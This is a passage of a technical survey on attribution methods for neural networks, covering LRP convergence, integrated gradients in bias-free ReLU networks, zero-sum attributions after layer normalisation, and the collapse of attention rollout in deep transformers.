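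The theorem applies to an infinite product of non-negative matrices that converge to a limit with no zero column and no two perpendicular columns. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. A 1 × 1 convolution doesn't mix different positions in the image, so the product converges separately at each position. Larger filters overlap, so the convergence spreads more slowly. In simulations with matrices sized like the layers of VGG-16, products of non-negative matrices converged to a single direction, to within rounding error, after seven multiplications.

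### Convergence in trained networks

The theorem describes a limit, so its importance depends on how close real networks come to it. Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at the final layer with two random vectors, propagated both back and measured the cosine similarity of the results. They used five random vectors for each of 200 images and tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for small photos. At convolutional layers, they compared the vectors separately at each position.

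| Method | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Gradient, LRP-z | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |
| LRP-αβ with α = 1, β = 0; deep Taylor decomposition | Yes, as the theorem predicts |
| LRP-αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | Yes, though some entries are negative |
| LRP-αβ with α = 5, β = 4 | Weaker in VGG-16, considerable in ResNet-50 |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution | Yes, though their backward pass is not a matrix product |

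The converging methods all reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, except for the weaker case in VGG-16. Convergence did not require a very deep network, since the z⁺ rule had a median similarity above 0.999999 in the six-layer network.

DeepLIFT provides the best evidence that the signs are responsible. It compares each activation with its value for a reference input and tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that influence, DeepLIFT converged as well.

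Users therefore can't rely on the map to learn about a particular class. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random one using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. With the z⁺ rule in VGG-16, the maps of one picture for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

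Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because the usual test datasets show one object per image, so a map that outlines the object seems right. They also think the problem may matter less in some applications, such as one group's use of the z⁺ rule to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Local, low-level features may be enough there, and there is no second object that the map should distinguish from the first. But a doctor who wants to know why the network chose one diagnosis over another would still get nearly the same map for both.

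### Reliability under occlusion

Maps that fail the weight randomisation test can still do well at finding the regions that influence a network's output. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each picture with blurred copies and measured how far the output fell. Over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, it fell further when the regions were chosen by guided backpropagation or several versions of LRP than when they were chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The researchers, some of whom developed LRP, also criticise weight randomisation as a way to rank methods, but accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanation.

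Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer one explanation for both results in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that guided backpropagation, the z⁺ rule and similar methods all discard negative terms during the backward pass, which aligns the map with the input image. In their view, the map shows which information from the image the network used rather than how important each pixel was. Randomizing the weights in the upper layers preserves this alignment, so the map stays the same. Covering the highlighted pixels still changes the output because those pixels feed many active neurons.

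Their proof extends the result of Nie and colleagues from normally distributed weights to any random weights that favour no direction. A test on VGG-16 supports the extension. Weights drawn from a ring, which are not normal but favour no direction, gave about the same alignment as normal weights. Alignment was clearly worse with weights drawn from a cube, which favour the directions of its corners.

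Zheng and colleagues also challenge the rank-one argument, which they take to imply that no change to the top layers can affect the map. When they set most of the upper weights to zero, keeping only 0.25% of a linear layer's input neurons, the maps lost much of their content. This shows that the maps are not completely insensitive to the later layers. It does not refute the theorem, because the theorem excludes matrices with zero or perpendicular columns, and such severe pruning can produce both. The measured convergence was also separate for each position, so later layers can still have some influence on how bright each part of the map is.

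The occlusion results are good evidence that the highlighted pixels matter to the network, but weaker evidence that the map explains a particular decision. If a photo shows only a cat, blurring the cat will lower the "cat" score, so a method that highlights the cat will pass the occlusion test even if it highlights the same pixels for "dog".

### Mixed rules

Supporters of LRP reply that nobody should use the z⁺ rule in every layer. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), a paper by LRP's developers, uses three rules: LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ in the middle, and a rule for bounded inputs near the pixels. LRP-ε is LRP-z with a small constant that prevents division by numbers close to zero. The mixture is a compromise because LRP-z alone would avoid convergence but usually gives a noisy map, as *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) notes.

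Earlier advice was less clear. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the z⁺ rule was more stable than α = 2, β = 1 on the deep classifier GoogLeNet. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) recommended mixed rules but listed using the z⁺ rule in every hidden layer as an alternative default. The criticism therefore applies to a configuration that the developers had proposed.

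Sixt and colleagues tested LRP-z in the fully connected layers combined with LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers, which *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes as a suggested "best practice". In VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, the maps did change when the weights were random, but mostly whole areas became brighter or darker while the fine detail stayed the same, because convergence began as soon as the relevance reached the convolutional layers. In ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the combination did not solve the problem. The average pooling before that layer sends the same signal back to all 49 positions of the last convolutional grid, and the convolutions below then converge.

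Their experiments did not include LRP-γ, whose behaviour depends on γ. For the neuron with contributions of 3 and −2, γ = 0.01 gives shares of 2.94 and −1.94, almost the same as LRP-z. As γ grows, the shares approach 1 and 0, as under the z⁺ rule. Binder and colleagues used a large γ near the pixels and a small one near the output, so the upper layers keep their negative relevance. When they randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, the outlines of a face, a hat and a fish remained in the maps. They consider this correct, because a feature that the lower layers do not respond to must stay irrelevant whatever the upper layers do. This explains why blank areas stay blank, but it does not show that the maps distinguish between classes.

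Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, regard the low sensitivity of LRP-αβ as a form of robustness. They prove an upper bound on the size of its attributions that, unlike the corresponding bound for the gradient, does not depend on the size of the weights. This makes averages over many altered copies of a picture more predictable. But the bound does not address the rank-one argument, which concerns the direction of the attributions and so the pattern that a user sees. It limits only their size, which is lost when a map is rescaled.

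## Gradient attributions in ReLU networks and after layer normalisation

LRP-z avoids the convergence that makes other backward rules insensitive to the later layers, and in a ReLU network without biases it equals the gradient times the input. Integrated gradients gives the same result there, although it computes dozens or hundreds of gradients instead of one. The results match because multiplying every input by a positive factor multiplies the network's output by the same factor. After layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, such scaling leaves the output unchanged, so the attributions add up to zero whatever the output is.

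### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Gradient times input gives feature i the score xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, the feature's value times the slope of the output with respect to it. In the loan model, these scores were the terms that add up to an applicant's total. But a deep network's output can stop changing as an input increases. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input is zero, even though x is the only input that could have raised the output.

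Integrated gradients, which they introduced, also counts the slopes on the way from the baseline x̄ to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt.

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. For any continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x̄), a property known as completeness.

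Integrated gradients also satisfies several other axioms. A feature that the function does not use gets zero attribution, and two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Many paths from the baseline to the input satisfy these axioms, but Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight line always gives equal scores to two interchangeable features with equal values. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, each of which requires computing one gradient.

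### Homogeneous functions

A function is homogeneous of degree k if f(ax) = aᵏf(x) for every a above 0. Doubling the input then multiplies the output by 2ᵏ. Differentiating both sides with respect to a, and then setting a = 1, gives Euler's theorem:

x₁ · ∂f/∂x₁ + … + x_D · ∂f/∂x_D = k · f(x).

The left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores, so they always add up to k times the output. Differentiating with respect to xᵢ instead shows that the slope at ax is aᵏ⁻¹ times the slope at x. With a baseline of zero, every point on the path has the form tx, and the slope at x comes out of the integral:

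IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) · ∫₀¹ tᵏ⁻¹ dt = (1/k) · xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x).

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove this for every k ≥ 1 in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. Sarpong and Commey's example f(x) = x₁x₂ has degree 2, so each feature's attribution at (1, 1) is ½, half of what gradient times input gives.

### ReLU networks with and without biases

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Matrix multiplication, average pooling and max-pooling behave the same way, so a network built only from these parts has degree 1, and the two attributions are equal. Suppose f(x) = ReLU(w · x) with w = (2, −1) and x = (3, 1). The output is 5, and the gradient is (2, −1) along the whole path from zero. Both methods give (6, −1), whose entries sum to the output.

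Biases break the identity because they do not grow with the input. Suppose the network is f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 4) + ReLU(x₂), again evaluated at (3, 1), where its output is 2. The first ReLU is now active only in the last fifth of the path.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |

Gradient times input misses the second feature, and its total exceeds the output by 4. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that the output always equals gradient times input plus a bias term, which is the sum of each bias multiplied by the output's gradient with respect to that bias. Here that gives 6 + 1 × (−4) = 2. They add that batch normalisation acts as a hidden bias because it shifts activations by averages recorded during training. In the networks they examined, this hidden bias was often much larger than the ordinary biases.

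Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. For each, they measured how far gradient times input was from a numerical approximation of integrated gradients.

| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative difference, with biases | 79.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| Relative difference, without biases | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Top-5 accuracy, with biases | 79.21% | 90.44% | 92.56% |
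| Top-5 accuracy, without biases | 78.54% | 90.25% | 91.12% |

The small remaining differences in the second row come from approximating the integral. In ordinary networks, the two methods give very different maps, so the identity does not apply to most published uses of integrated gradients on image classifiers.

### A cheap route to completeness

Hesse and colleagues present the identity as an advantage. Some developers put attributions into the training objective, for instance to penalise a network for relying on a feature it should ignore. This requires a new attribution at every training step, and computing hundreds of gradients per step is too slow. In a network without biases, a single gradient is enough to compute the integral exactly, and the resulting attribution satisfies all the same axioms.

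They tested this on a US health survey, where a small network predicted from 118 medical attributes whether a person would be alive ten years later. Each of 200 runs used only 100 training examples, and the training objective rewarded attributions concentrated on a few features. Their method gave the best predictions among those that need one gradient. Expected gradients, which samples random points on the path, needed about 32 samples to match it and did slightly better with more. Hesse and colleagues estimate that 32 samples would take about 130 times as long for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

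Despite the identity, the score still depends on the input and on weights from every layer, so it is not trivial in the way that a TCAV score before a linear layer is. But the two methods always produce the same map on a network without biases, so their agreement there is not independent confirmation. Their benchmark scores must also match, so a high score is evidence for the attribution but a tie adds none. On the AlexNet without biases, both methods scored 7.38 on a test that blurs the least important pixels and checks how high the correct logit stays, while random attributions scored 3.81.

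Removing the biases also removes an inconsistency in integrated gradients that Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate with a function equal to x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The second formula applies at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), yet integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the first point and (10, 6) at the second, so the more important feature changes from x₂ to x₁. This happens because the path from zero crosses from one region into the other. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling an input by a positive number doesn't change which ReLUs are active, so a straight path from zero stays in one region. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no saliency map can in general be complete and depend only on the region. Without biases, the gradient does both, because it is constant within each region and its dot product with the input is the output.

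Satisfying good axioms does not guarantee that an attribution shows the effect of removing a feature. A ReLU network without biases can compute min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, both methods give the first feature 1 and the second 0, although setting either feature to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues mention that a method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the features could change, gives each feature ½, and they find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. The answer (1, 0) describes the effect of small changes, so an auditor who wants to know what would happen if a feature were absent needs a different method.

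*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) summarises a related theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Such a method may do no better than chance at predicting how a model responds to local changes. This failure is not inevitable. In a ReLU network without biases, dividing a score by its nonzero input value gives the exact slope, which predicts the effect of small enough changes. The slope can mispredict the effect of larger changes, as it does for min(x₁, x₂) when the second feature drops to zero.

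The shortcut has practical drawbacks too. The network must output zero for a zero input, it loses a little accuracy, and the analyst cannot choose the baseline. With a zero baseline, features close to zero get low scores even when their low values are important.

### Layer normalisation and degree zero

Layer normalisation takes the activations x of one token, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

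LN(x)ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If we ignore ε, doubling every activation doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the output stays the same. Layer normalisation is therefore homogeneous of degree 0, and so is anything the network computes from its output alone. By Euler's theorem, the gradient-times-input scores at the layer normalisation input sum to zero, however large the network's final output is.

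A simplified version divides the first of two numbers by the length of the vector, f(x) = x₁/|x|. At x = (3, 4), the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. The slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are x₂²/|x|³ = 16/125 = 0.128 and −x₁x₂/|x|³ = −12/125 = −0.096. Multiplied by the inputs, they give scores of +0.384 and −0.384. The signs make sense because raising x₁ turns the vector towards the first axis and raising x₂ turns it away. But the scores sum to zero, so they don't account for the output of 0.6.

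Integrated gradients with a zero baseline does not help. The slope at tx is 1/t times the slope at x, and the integral of 1/t from 0 to 1 is infinite. This divergence does not show up in software, which adds up a finite number of points. With the n points t = 1/n, 2/n, …, n/n, the slope at (j/n)x is n/j times the slope at x, so the average is the slope at x multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

| Steps | Multiplier | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
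|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.384 | −0.384 |
| 20 | 3.60 | 1.38 | −1.38 |
| 50 | 4.50 | 1.73 | −1.73 |
| 300 | 6.28 | 2.41 | −2.41 |

The integrated gradient is therefore gradient times input, multiplied by a number that depends only on the step count and the choice of points within each interval. Each doubling of the steps adds about 0.69 to the multiplier, without limit. With 50 steps, using the midpoints of the intervals gives 5.88 instead of 4.50. Heat maps rescaled to a common range look the same in every case, but a difference in the size of scores between two studies may come from these settings.

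Completeness fails here because f equals 0.6 everywhere on the path except at zero, where it is undefined. The constant ε restores completeness in theory, because the output then rises from 0 at the baseline to 0.6 within a tiny stretch of the path. A fine enough sum would include this rise, but if we add ε = 0.00001 to the squared length in the example, the scores from 300 steps add up to only about 0.025.

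Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, reach similar results by a different route. They study FullGrad, Srinivas and Fleuret's method, which counts biases as additional inputs and is complete for networks made of locally affine parts. They prove that the scores add up to twice the output for a product of two locally affine functions, and to zero for a quotient. These are cases of Euler's theorem, for degrees 2 and 0. They also prove that the sum for layer normalisation approaches zero as ε does, and that the same holds for integrated gradients with a fixed number of steps. Only the sum vanishes, although they describe the attributions themselves as vanishing. The individual scores can be large, and for integrated gradients they grow with the step count.

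In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed that the sum of the scores before layer normalisation equals ε/(σ² + ε) times the sum after it. With a variance σ² of 1 and ε = 0.00001, the first sum is about 1/100,000 of the second, a loss they call relevance collapse.

### Where the sum is zero in a real transformer

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each block computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector, so the old value remains as one term of the sum. In most current language models, each block normalises a copy of the vector before using it, and the model applies a final normalisation just before computing the logits.

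The zero sum is exact at that last normalisation, apart from ε, because the logits depend on the residual stream only through it. It is equally exact at the input of models such as BERT, which first normalise each token's embedding (the vector representing the word and its position). Analysts often sum the scores over a vector's entries to get one score per token. In BERT, this total is practically zero for every token if they compute the scores for the full embedding.

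In other models, the residual connection weakens the result at earlier layers. Suppose a block receives x = (2, 4), adds b = (1, 0) and passes on (3, 4), and the output is again the first entry of the vector passed on, divided by that vector's length. The block computes b from a normalised copy of x, so scaling x leaves b unchanged. The scores for x add up to 2 × 0.128 − 4 × 0.096 = −0.128, and the score for b is +0.128. The total for x is therefore the negative of the block's contribution, rather than zero or the output. With more blocks, the total no longer has such a simple form.

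Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the output in two trained transformers. In the one that classified handwritten digits, the sum and the output were almost anticorrelated. The example shows that a sum can have the opposite sign to the output, but it does not prove that this happened in that transformer.

Attention adds a separate error because it averages the tokens' vectors using weights that depend on those vectors. Ali and colleagues show that the total attribution changes whenever the weights and the vectors vary together, which they usually do. No constant factor can correct this error, because attention has no fixed degree of homogeneity.

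Mehri and colleagues measured the combined error in seven vision transformers by comparing the total attribution with the logit on 100 images. The total was off by 8.3 on average for gradient times input and by 6.2 for integrated gradients with 50 steps, even though completeness is the main argument for integrated gradients.

### Holding the denominator constant

The usual repair changes only the backward pass, which treats the denominator of layer normalisation as a constant. In the example, x₁/|x| becomes x₁/5, with slopes (0.2, 0) and scores (0.6, 0), and the scores add up to the output. Ali and colleagues proposed this for layer normalisation and also held the attention weights constant. Mehri and colleagues extended it to other parts of the network, for example by halving the slopes where two branches multiply each other. These rules keep negative terms, so the argument about non-negative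 matrices does not apply to them.

The repaired slopes equal the network's true slopes plus an extra piece that points along the input: (0.2, 0) = (0.128, −0.096) + (0.072, 0.096). The extra piece brings the sum up to 0.6, but it also implies that a longer vector would raise the output, which is false because f depends only on direction. The repaired score measures how much each entry contributes to the output once the scale is given. A score of 0 for x₂ is reasonable in that sense, but it is wrong for a user who wants to know whether x₂ affects the output, because raising x₂ from 4 to 5 lowers the output from 0.6 to 0.51.

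Tests on real images give better evidence of whether the repair helps. Mehri and colleagues removed each image's patches from highest to lowest attribution and tracked how often the network kept its original prediction. Their score is 100 minus the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. They tested the vision transformer ViT-B on four datasets, including X-rays from the MURA collection.

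| Method | ImageNet | MURA | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 26.5 | 15.1 | 26.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 23.8 | 36.6 |
| Gradient times input, before → after | 34.4 → 38.6 | 25.5 → 21.6 | 37.0 → 38.1 |
| GradCAM over several layers, before → after | 45.6 → 61.4 | 24.0 → 34.7 | 44.5 → 56.8 |
| FullGrad over all layers, before → after | 44.2 → 63.1 | 32.8 → 43.2 | 48.1 → 62.8 |

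Gradient times input beat the random order by ten points before any repair. The test removes patches in order of their scores, so it depends only on the ranking, and scores with the wrong total can still rank patches usefully. The repair added 1.1 points on average and made the X-ray result worse. Methods that combine several layers gained much more. The benefit also depends on the network. Across seven other vision transformers, the repair raised gradient times input from 30.7 to 45.1 on ImageNet, compared with 25.4 for a random order.

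Mehri and colleagues also switched off individual repairs in one of these networks, EVA2-S. The all-layer version of FullGrad scored 71.7 with every repair and 48.0 with none. The score fell to 49.9 without the layer normalisation repair, but only to 65.2 without the attention repair. They conclude that layer normalisation matters most. But switching off both repairs gave 61.2, a better score than switching off the layer normalisation repair alone. The repairs therefore interact, and the 22-point drop does not measure the effect of the layer normalisation repair in isolation.

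Ali and colleagues also found that repairing layer normalisation helped more than repairing attention in text models. They started from a blank sentence, filled in the words from most to least relevant and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, the score was 0.664 for a random order and 0.847 for gradient times input. Repairing only attention gave 0.855, repairing only layer normalisation gave 0.907, and repairing both gave 0.908.

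In *LibraGrad*, the repaired FullGrad had a completeness error of 0.0 on all seven networks. The repair guarantees this for any weights, trained or random, so the result is not evidence of quality. Mehri and colleagues rightly treat it as a check that their code is correct.

### Repairs in language models

Researchers studying language models want to score internal components more often than input words. The most direct method, activation patching, runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's activations with those from another prompt and records how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two sets of activations.

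Using a second prompt instead of zero avoids the zero sum even without the repair. In the small example, moving from (3, 4) to (4, 3) raises the output from 0.6 to 0.8, and the true slopes predict a rise of 0.224. The repaired slopes predict exactly 0.2, because the two vectors have the same length. Moving from (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the output unchanged. The true slopes correctly predict no change, but the repaired slopes predict a rise of 0.6. The repair should therefore work well when the two prompts produce activations of similar length.

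In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) applied the repair to attribution patching in eight language models. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives another an object, with the two names swapped in the second prompt. For the fully connected layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the estimates and activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Gains were smaller for attention outputs. The method changes the treatment of layer normalisation, attention and activation functions together, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from the change to the layer normalisation denominator. The two prompts in each pair probably also have activations of similar length, which favours the repair.

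A later comparison by Arora and colleagues supports this. They trained a ranking of components by learning which ones a model needs in order to keep its answer, then compared it with rankings from gradients. The rankings from the gradient methods that performed poorly differed from the learned ranking on the fully connected layers but not on attention. AttnLRP, which also modifies the backward pass, gave rankings close to the learned ranking and to those from direct interventions.

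In attention, the softmax turns raw scores into weights. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses an exact formula for how these weights differ between two inputs, instead of holding the softmax constant. If the raw scores of two tokens change from (0, 0) to (1.10, 0), the first token's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The gradient at the starting point predicts a rise of 0.27, and holding the softmax constant predicts none. The exact formula replaces the slope with an average over the two endpoints and gives 0.25. The method requires a second input for comparison.

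Training is another test of how much the discarded term matters. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) studies models that normalise the vectors from which attention computes its weights. Treating the norm as constant in the backward pass makes training worse, even though the forward pass is identical and has already divided the norm out. A repaired gradient can therefore divide up an output well but still poorly predict how the network responds when its weights or activations change.

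## Attention rollout in deep transformers

Attention weights are a popular explanation of transformers because they show how much each token draws on every other token within a layer. Attention rollout combines the weights of all the layers into one matrix, in which each row shows how much one final token draws on each input token. This score becomes trivial only with many layers, as the rows become alike and the explanation hardly depends on which final token the analyst chooses. In language models that read from left to right, the rows also approach a fixed pattern, with all the weight on the first token.

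### How rollout works

In each layer, an attention head scores how well a token matches every token it can attend to. The softmax of these scores gives the weights with which the head averages the tokens' value vectors. With n tokens, the weights form an n × n matrix A, where row i contains the weights used to compute the average for token i. A is row-stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and each row sums to one.

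The weights in a late layer do not refer to the original words, because each token's vector already mixes information from many of them. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout to undo this mixing:

1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer.
2. Replace the average A with (I + A)/2, where I is the identity matrix. This step counts the residual connection and attention as equal halves.
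3. Multiply the resulting matrices, with the last layer on the left, to get the rollout R.

Row i of R is the explanation for final token i. Its entry for input token j adds up all the paths from j to i through the layers, each weighted by the product of the shares along it.

### When every row is the same

The Dobrushin coefficient κ measures how much the rows of such a matrix differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two most dissimilar rows:

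κ(R) = ½ · max over i, k of Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − Rₖⱼ|.

κ is 0 if all rows are equal and 1 if two rows put their weight on entirely different tokens. In the earlier two-token example, the rows for one layer are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), so κ is 0.6.

Let v be the average of the n rows. Biccari and colleagues prove that

κ(R) ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − vⱼ| ≤ (2(n − 1)/n) · κ(R).

If κ is 0.01, the absolute differences between the entries of any row and those of v sum to less than 0.02. An analyst who asks why a vision model labelled one patch "sky" and another "grass" therefore gets nearly the same heat map for both.

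The shared row need not be uniform. The coefficient is 0 for a matrix whose entries are all 1/n, and also for one whose rows all put their full weight on the first token. Two images may still get different maps because their attention weights differ.

### How fast the rows converge

The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients. For a single layer, Biccari and colleagues show that

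κ((I + A)/2) ≤ (1 + κ(A))/2,

and multiplying these bounds gives a limit for the whole rollout. It can be a weak one. If κ(A) is 0.9 in every layer, each factor is 0.95 and the bound after 24 layers is still 0.29.

The residual half also limits how much one layer can contract. The coefficient of (I + A)/2 is never below (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), which is 0.49 for 72 tokens and approaches ½ as n grows. Uniform attention comes close to this floor. Every token receives the same average from the attention half, so the rows differ only through the identity half, and their differences halve exactly in each layer. After L layers, the coefficient is 2⁻ᴸ without any training, which gives an analytic null for the measured values.

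| Model | Layers | Measured coefficient | Uniform attention, 2⁻ᴸ | Average factor per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular transformer | 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.55 |
| Tabular transformer | 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 0.52 |
| Tabular transformer | 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 0.51 |
| DINOv2-S | 12 | 0.093 | 0.00024 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-B | 12 | 0.075 | 0.00024 | 0.81 |
| DINOv2-L | 24 | 0.0022 | 0.00000006 | 0.77 |

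Biccari and colleagues trained the tabular models to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. As depth increased from 3 to 20 layers, the coefficient fell by a factor of about 100,000, while the share of variance the models explained stayed between 0.68 and 0.70. All three coefficients are within a factor of 1.6 of the value for uniform attention, so the ½ in the rollout formula is enough to explain nearly all of the decay. Biccari and colleagues did not measure the coefficient in randomly initialised models, but any model with nearly uniform attention would show a similar decay.

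The DINOv2 figures come from *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026). DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers trained on images without labels. The rows of its rollout converge more slowly, but they are almost identical after 24 layers. Both papers average the rollouts over a dataset before computing the coefficient. The coefficient of the averaged rollout cannot exceed the mean coefficient for single inputs, so the rollout of one picture may be less uniform across rows than the table suggests.

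Rola also worked out exactly when the single-layer bound is an equality. Among the pairs of tokens whose rows differ most, there must be at least one pair in which neither token receives more attention from its partner than from itself. Two tokens that attend only to each other violate this condition. In that case, κ(A) is 1, but every entry of (I + A)/2 is ½, so its coefficient is 0. Random matrices met the condition 24–30% of the time. In the three DINOv2 models, attention among image patches met it for 24,566 of 24,576 combinations of image and layer.

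The bound for the full DINOv2-L model averaged 0.065, about thirty times the measured coefficient. The gap comes from multiplying the layers' coefficients and from averaging over images. It is therefore better to compute the coefficient from the finished rollout, which requires only the attention matrices from a forward pass.

A trained model can look unusually collapsed when compared with random matrices and unusually diverse when compared with uniform attention. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) found that products of independent random matrices approach identical rows more slowly than products of attention matrices from a trained transformer. The transformer's matrices are not independent, since later ones come closer to having identical rows as the tokens become more alike. Uniform attention without the residual half would reach identical rows after one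 layer.

### Causal masks and the first token

Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose each of three tokens attends equally to every token the mask allows. The rows of A are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so the rows of (I + A)/2 are (1, 0, 0), (¼, ¾, 0) and (⅙, ⅙, ⅔).

In each layer, the second token places 3/4 of its weight on itself and the rest on the first token, which attends only to itself. After L layers, the second token's weight on itself is therefore (3/4)ᴸ. The third token has a weight of (2/3)ᴸ on itself and 2[(3/4)ᴸ − (2/3)ᴸ] on the second.

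| Layers | Row of token 2 | Row of token 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.25, 0.75, 0) | (0.17, 0.17, 0.67) |
| 3 | (0.58, 0.42, 0) | (0.45, 0.25, 0.30) |
| 6 | (0.82, 0.18, 0) | (0.73, 0.18, 0.09) |
| 12 | (0.97, 0.03, 0) | (0.94, 0.05, 0.01) |

After twelve layers, the first token gets at least 94% of the influence in every row, although the example specifies no words or trained weights. As depth increases, the rows converge to a single row, which in this example depends only on the mask, so in the limit the rollout contains no information about the model or the text.

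In a longer prompt, weight can pass through many intermediate tokens, and the concentration takes more layers. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a formula for uniform causal attention without the residual half. If x is a token's relative position, from 0 at the start of a long prompt to 1 at the end, then after H layers its influence on the last token has density

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H − 1)!.

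After one layer, the formula equals 1 everywhere, so the first 1% of the prompt has 1% of the influence. After twelve layers, the first 1% has 99.7% of the influence. If rollout gives the residual connection half the weight in each layer, a path through twelve layers uses attention only six times on average. Averaging the formula over the number of times a path might use attention still gives the first 1% of the prompt 64% of the influence.

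Trained attention is not uniform, but *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) proves that the limit is the same for any text. The proof assumes that the query and key matrices and the products of the value matrices stay bounded. Softmax never assigns exactly zero weight, so every token keeps some path to the first one, and the weight on all other tokens shrinks exponentially with depth. A sliding window, which lets tokens attend only to their recent predecessors, slows this shrinkage but does not prevent it. If all tokens can attend to a fixed prefix, the prefix tokens share the weight.

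That theorem leaves out residual connections. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes them by giving attention a weight of λₜ in layer t and the residual path a weight of 1 − λₜ. Under similar boundedness assumptions, the rollout collapses onto the first token exactly when the λₜ sum to infinity. Standard rollout uses λₜ = ½ in every layer, so it still collapses, though more slowly than it would without residual connections.

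Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout only on models without a causal mask, and warned that it would favour the initial tokens in models with one. They advised analysts to first normalise for the number of tokens that each position can attend to.

### What rollout leaves out

In attention-only networks, the tokens' vectors also become identical, a phenomenon known as rank collapse. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu et al., 2024) proves this for any mask that leaves at least one token to which all others can attend, directly or through other tokens, such as the causal mask. It also proves that layer normalisation can prevent the collapse if the value matrices are suitable. In four pretrained language models, including BERT and GPT-2, the token vectors kept full rank in every layer, though they increasingly pointed in similar directions.

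DINOv2-L works well even though its rollout collapses. With a coefficient of 0.0022, the rollout assigns nearly the same mixture of input patches to every output patch. Yet the network's patch features are good enough for labelling individual pixels and estimating depth from one image, which would be impossible if the features were interchangeable. Rola concludes that the parts of the network that rollout omits must keep the features distinct. These parts are the value and output projections, the fully connected layers, normalisation and the true strength of the residual path, which DINOv2 scales with learned factors.

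The projections affect how attention changes each token's value. For example, suppose two tokens hold the numbers 3 and 1 and each attends equally to both, so each receives the average, 2. The projections multiply this average by some factor before the layer adds it to the old values.

| Factor | New values of the two tokens |
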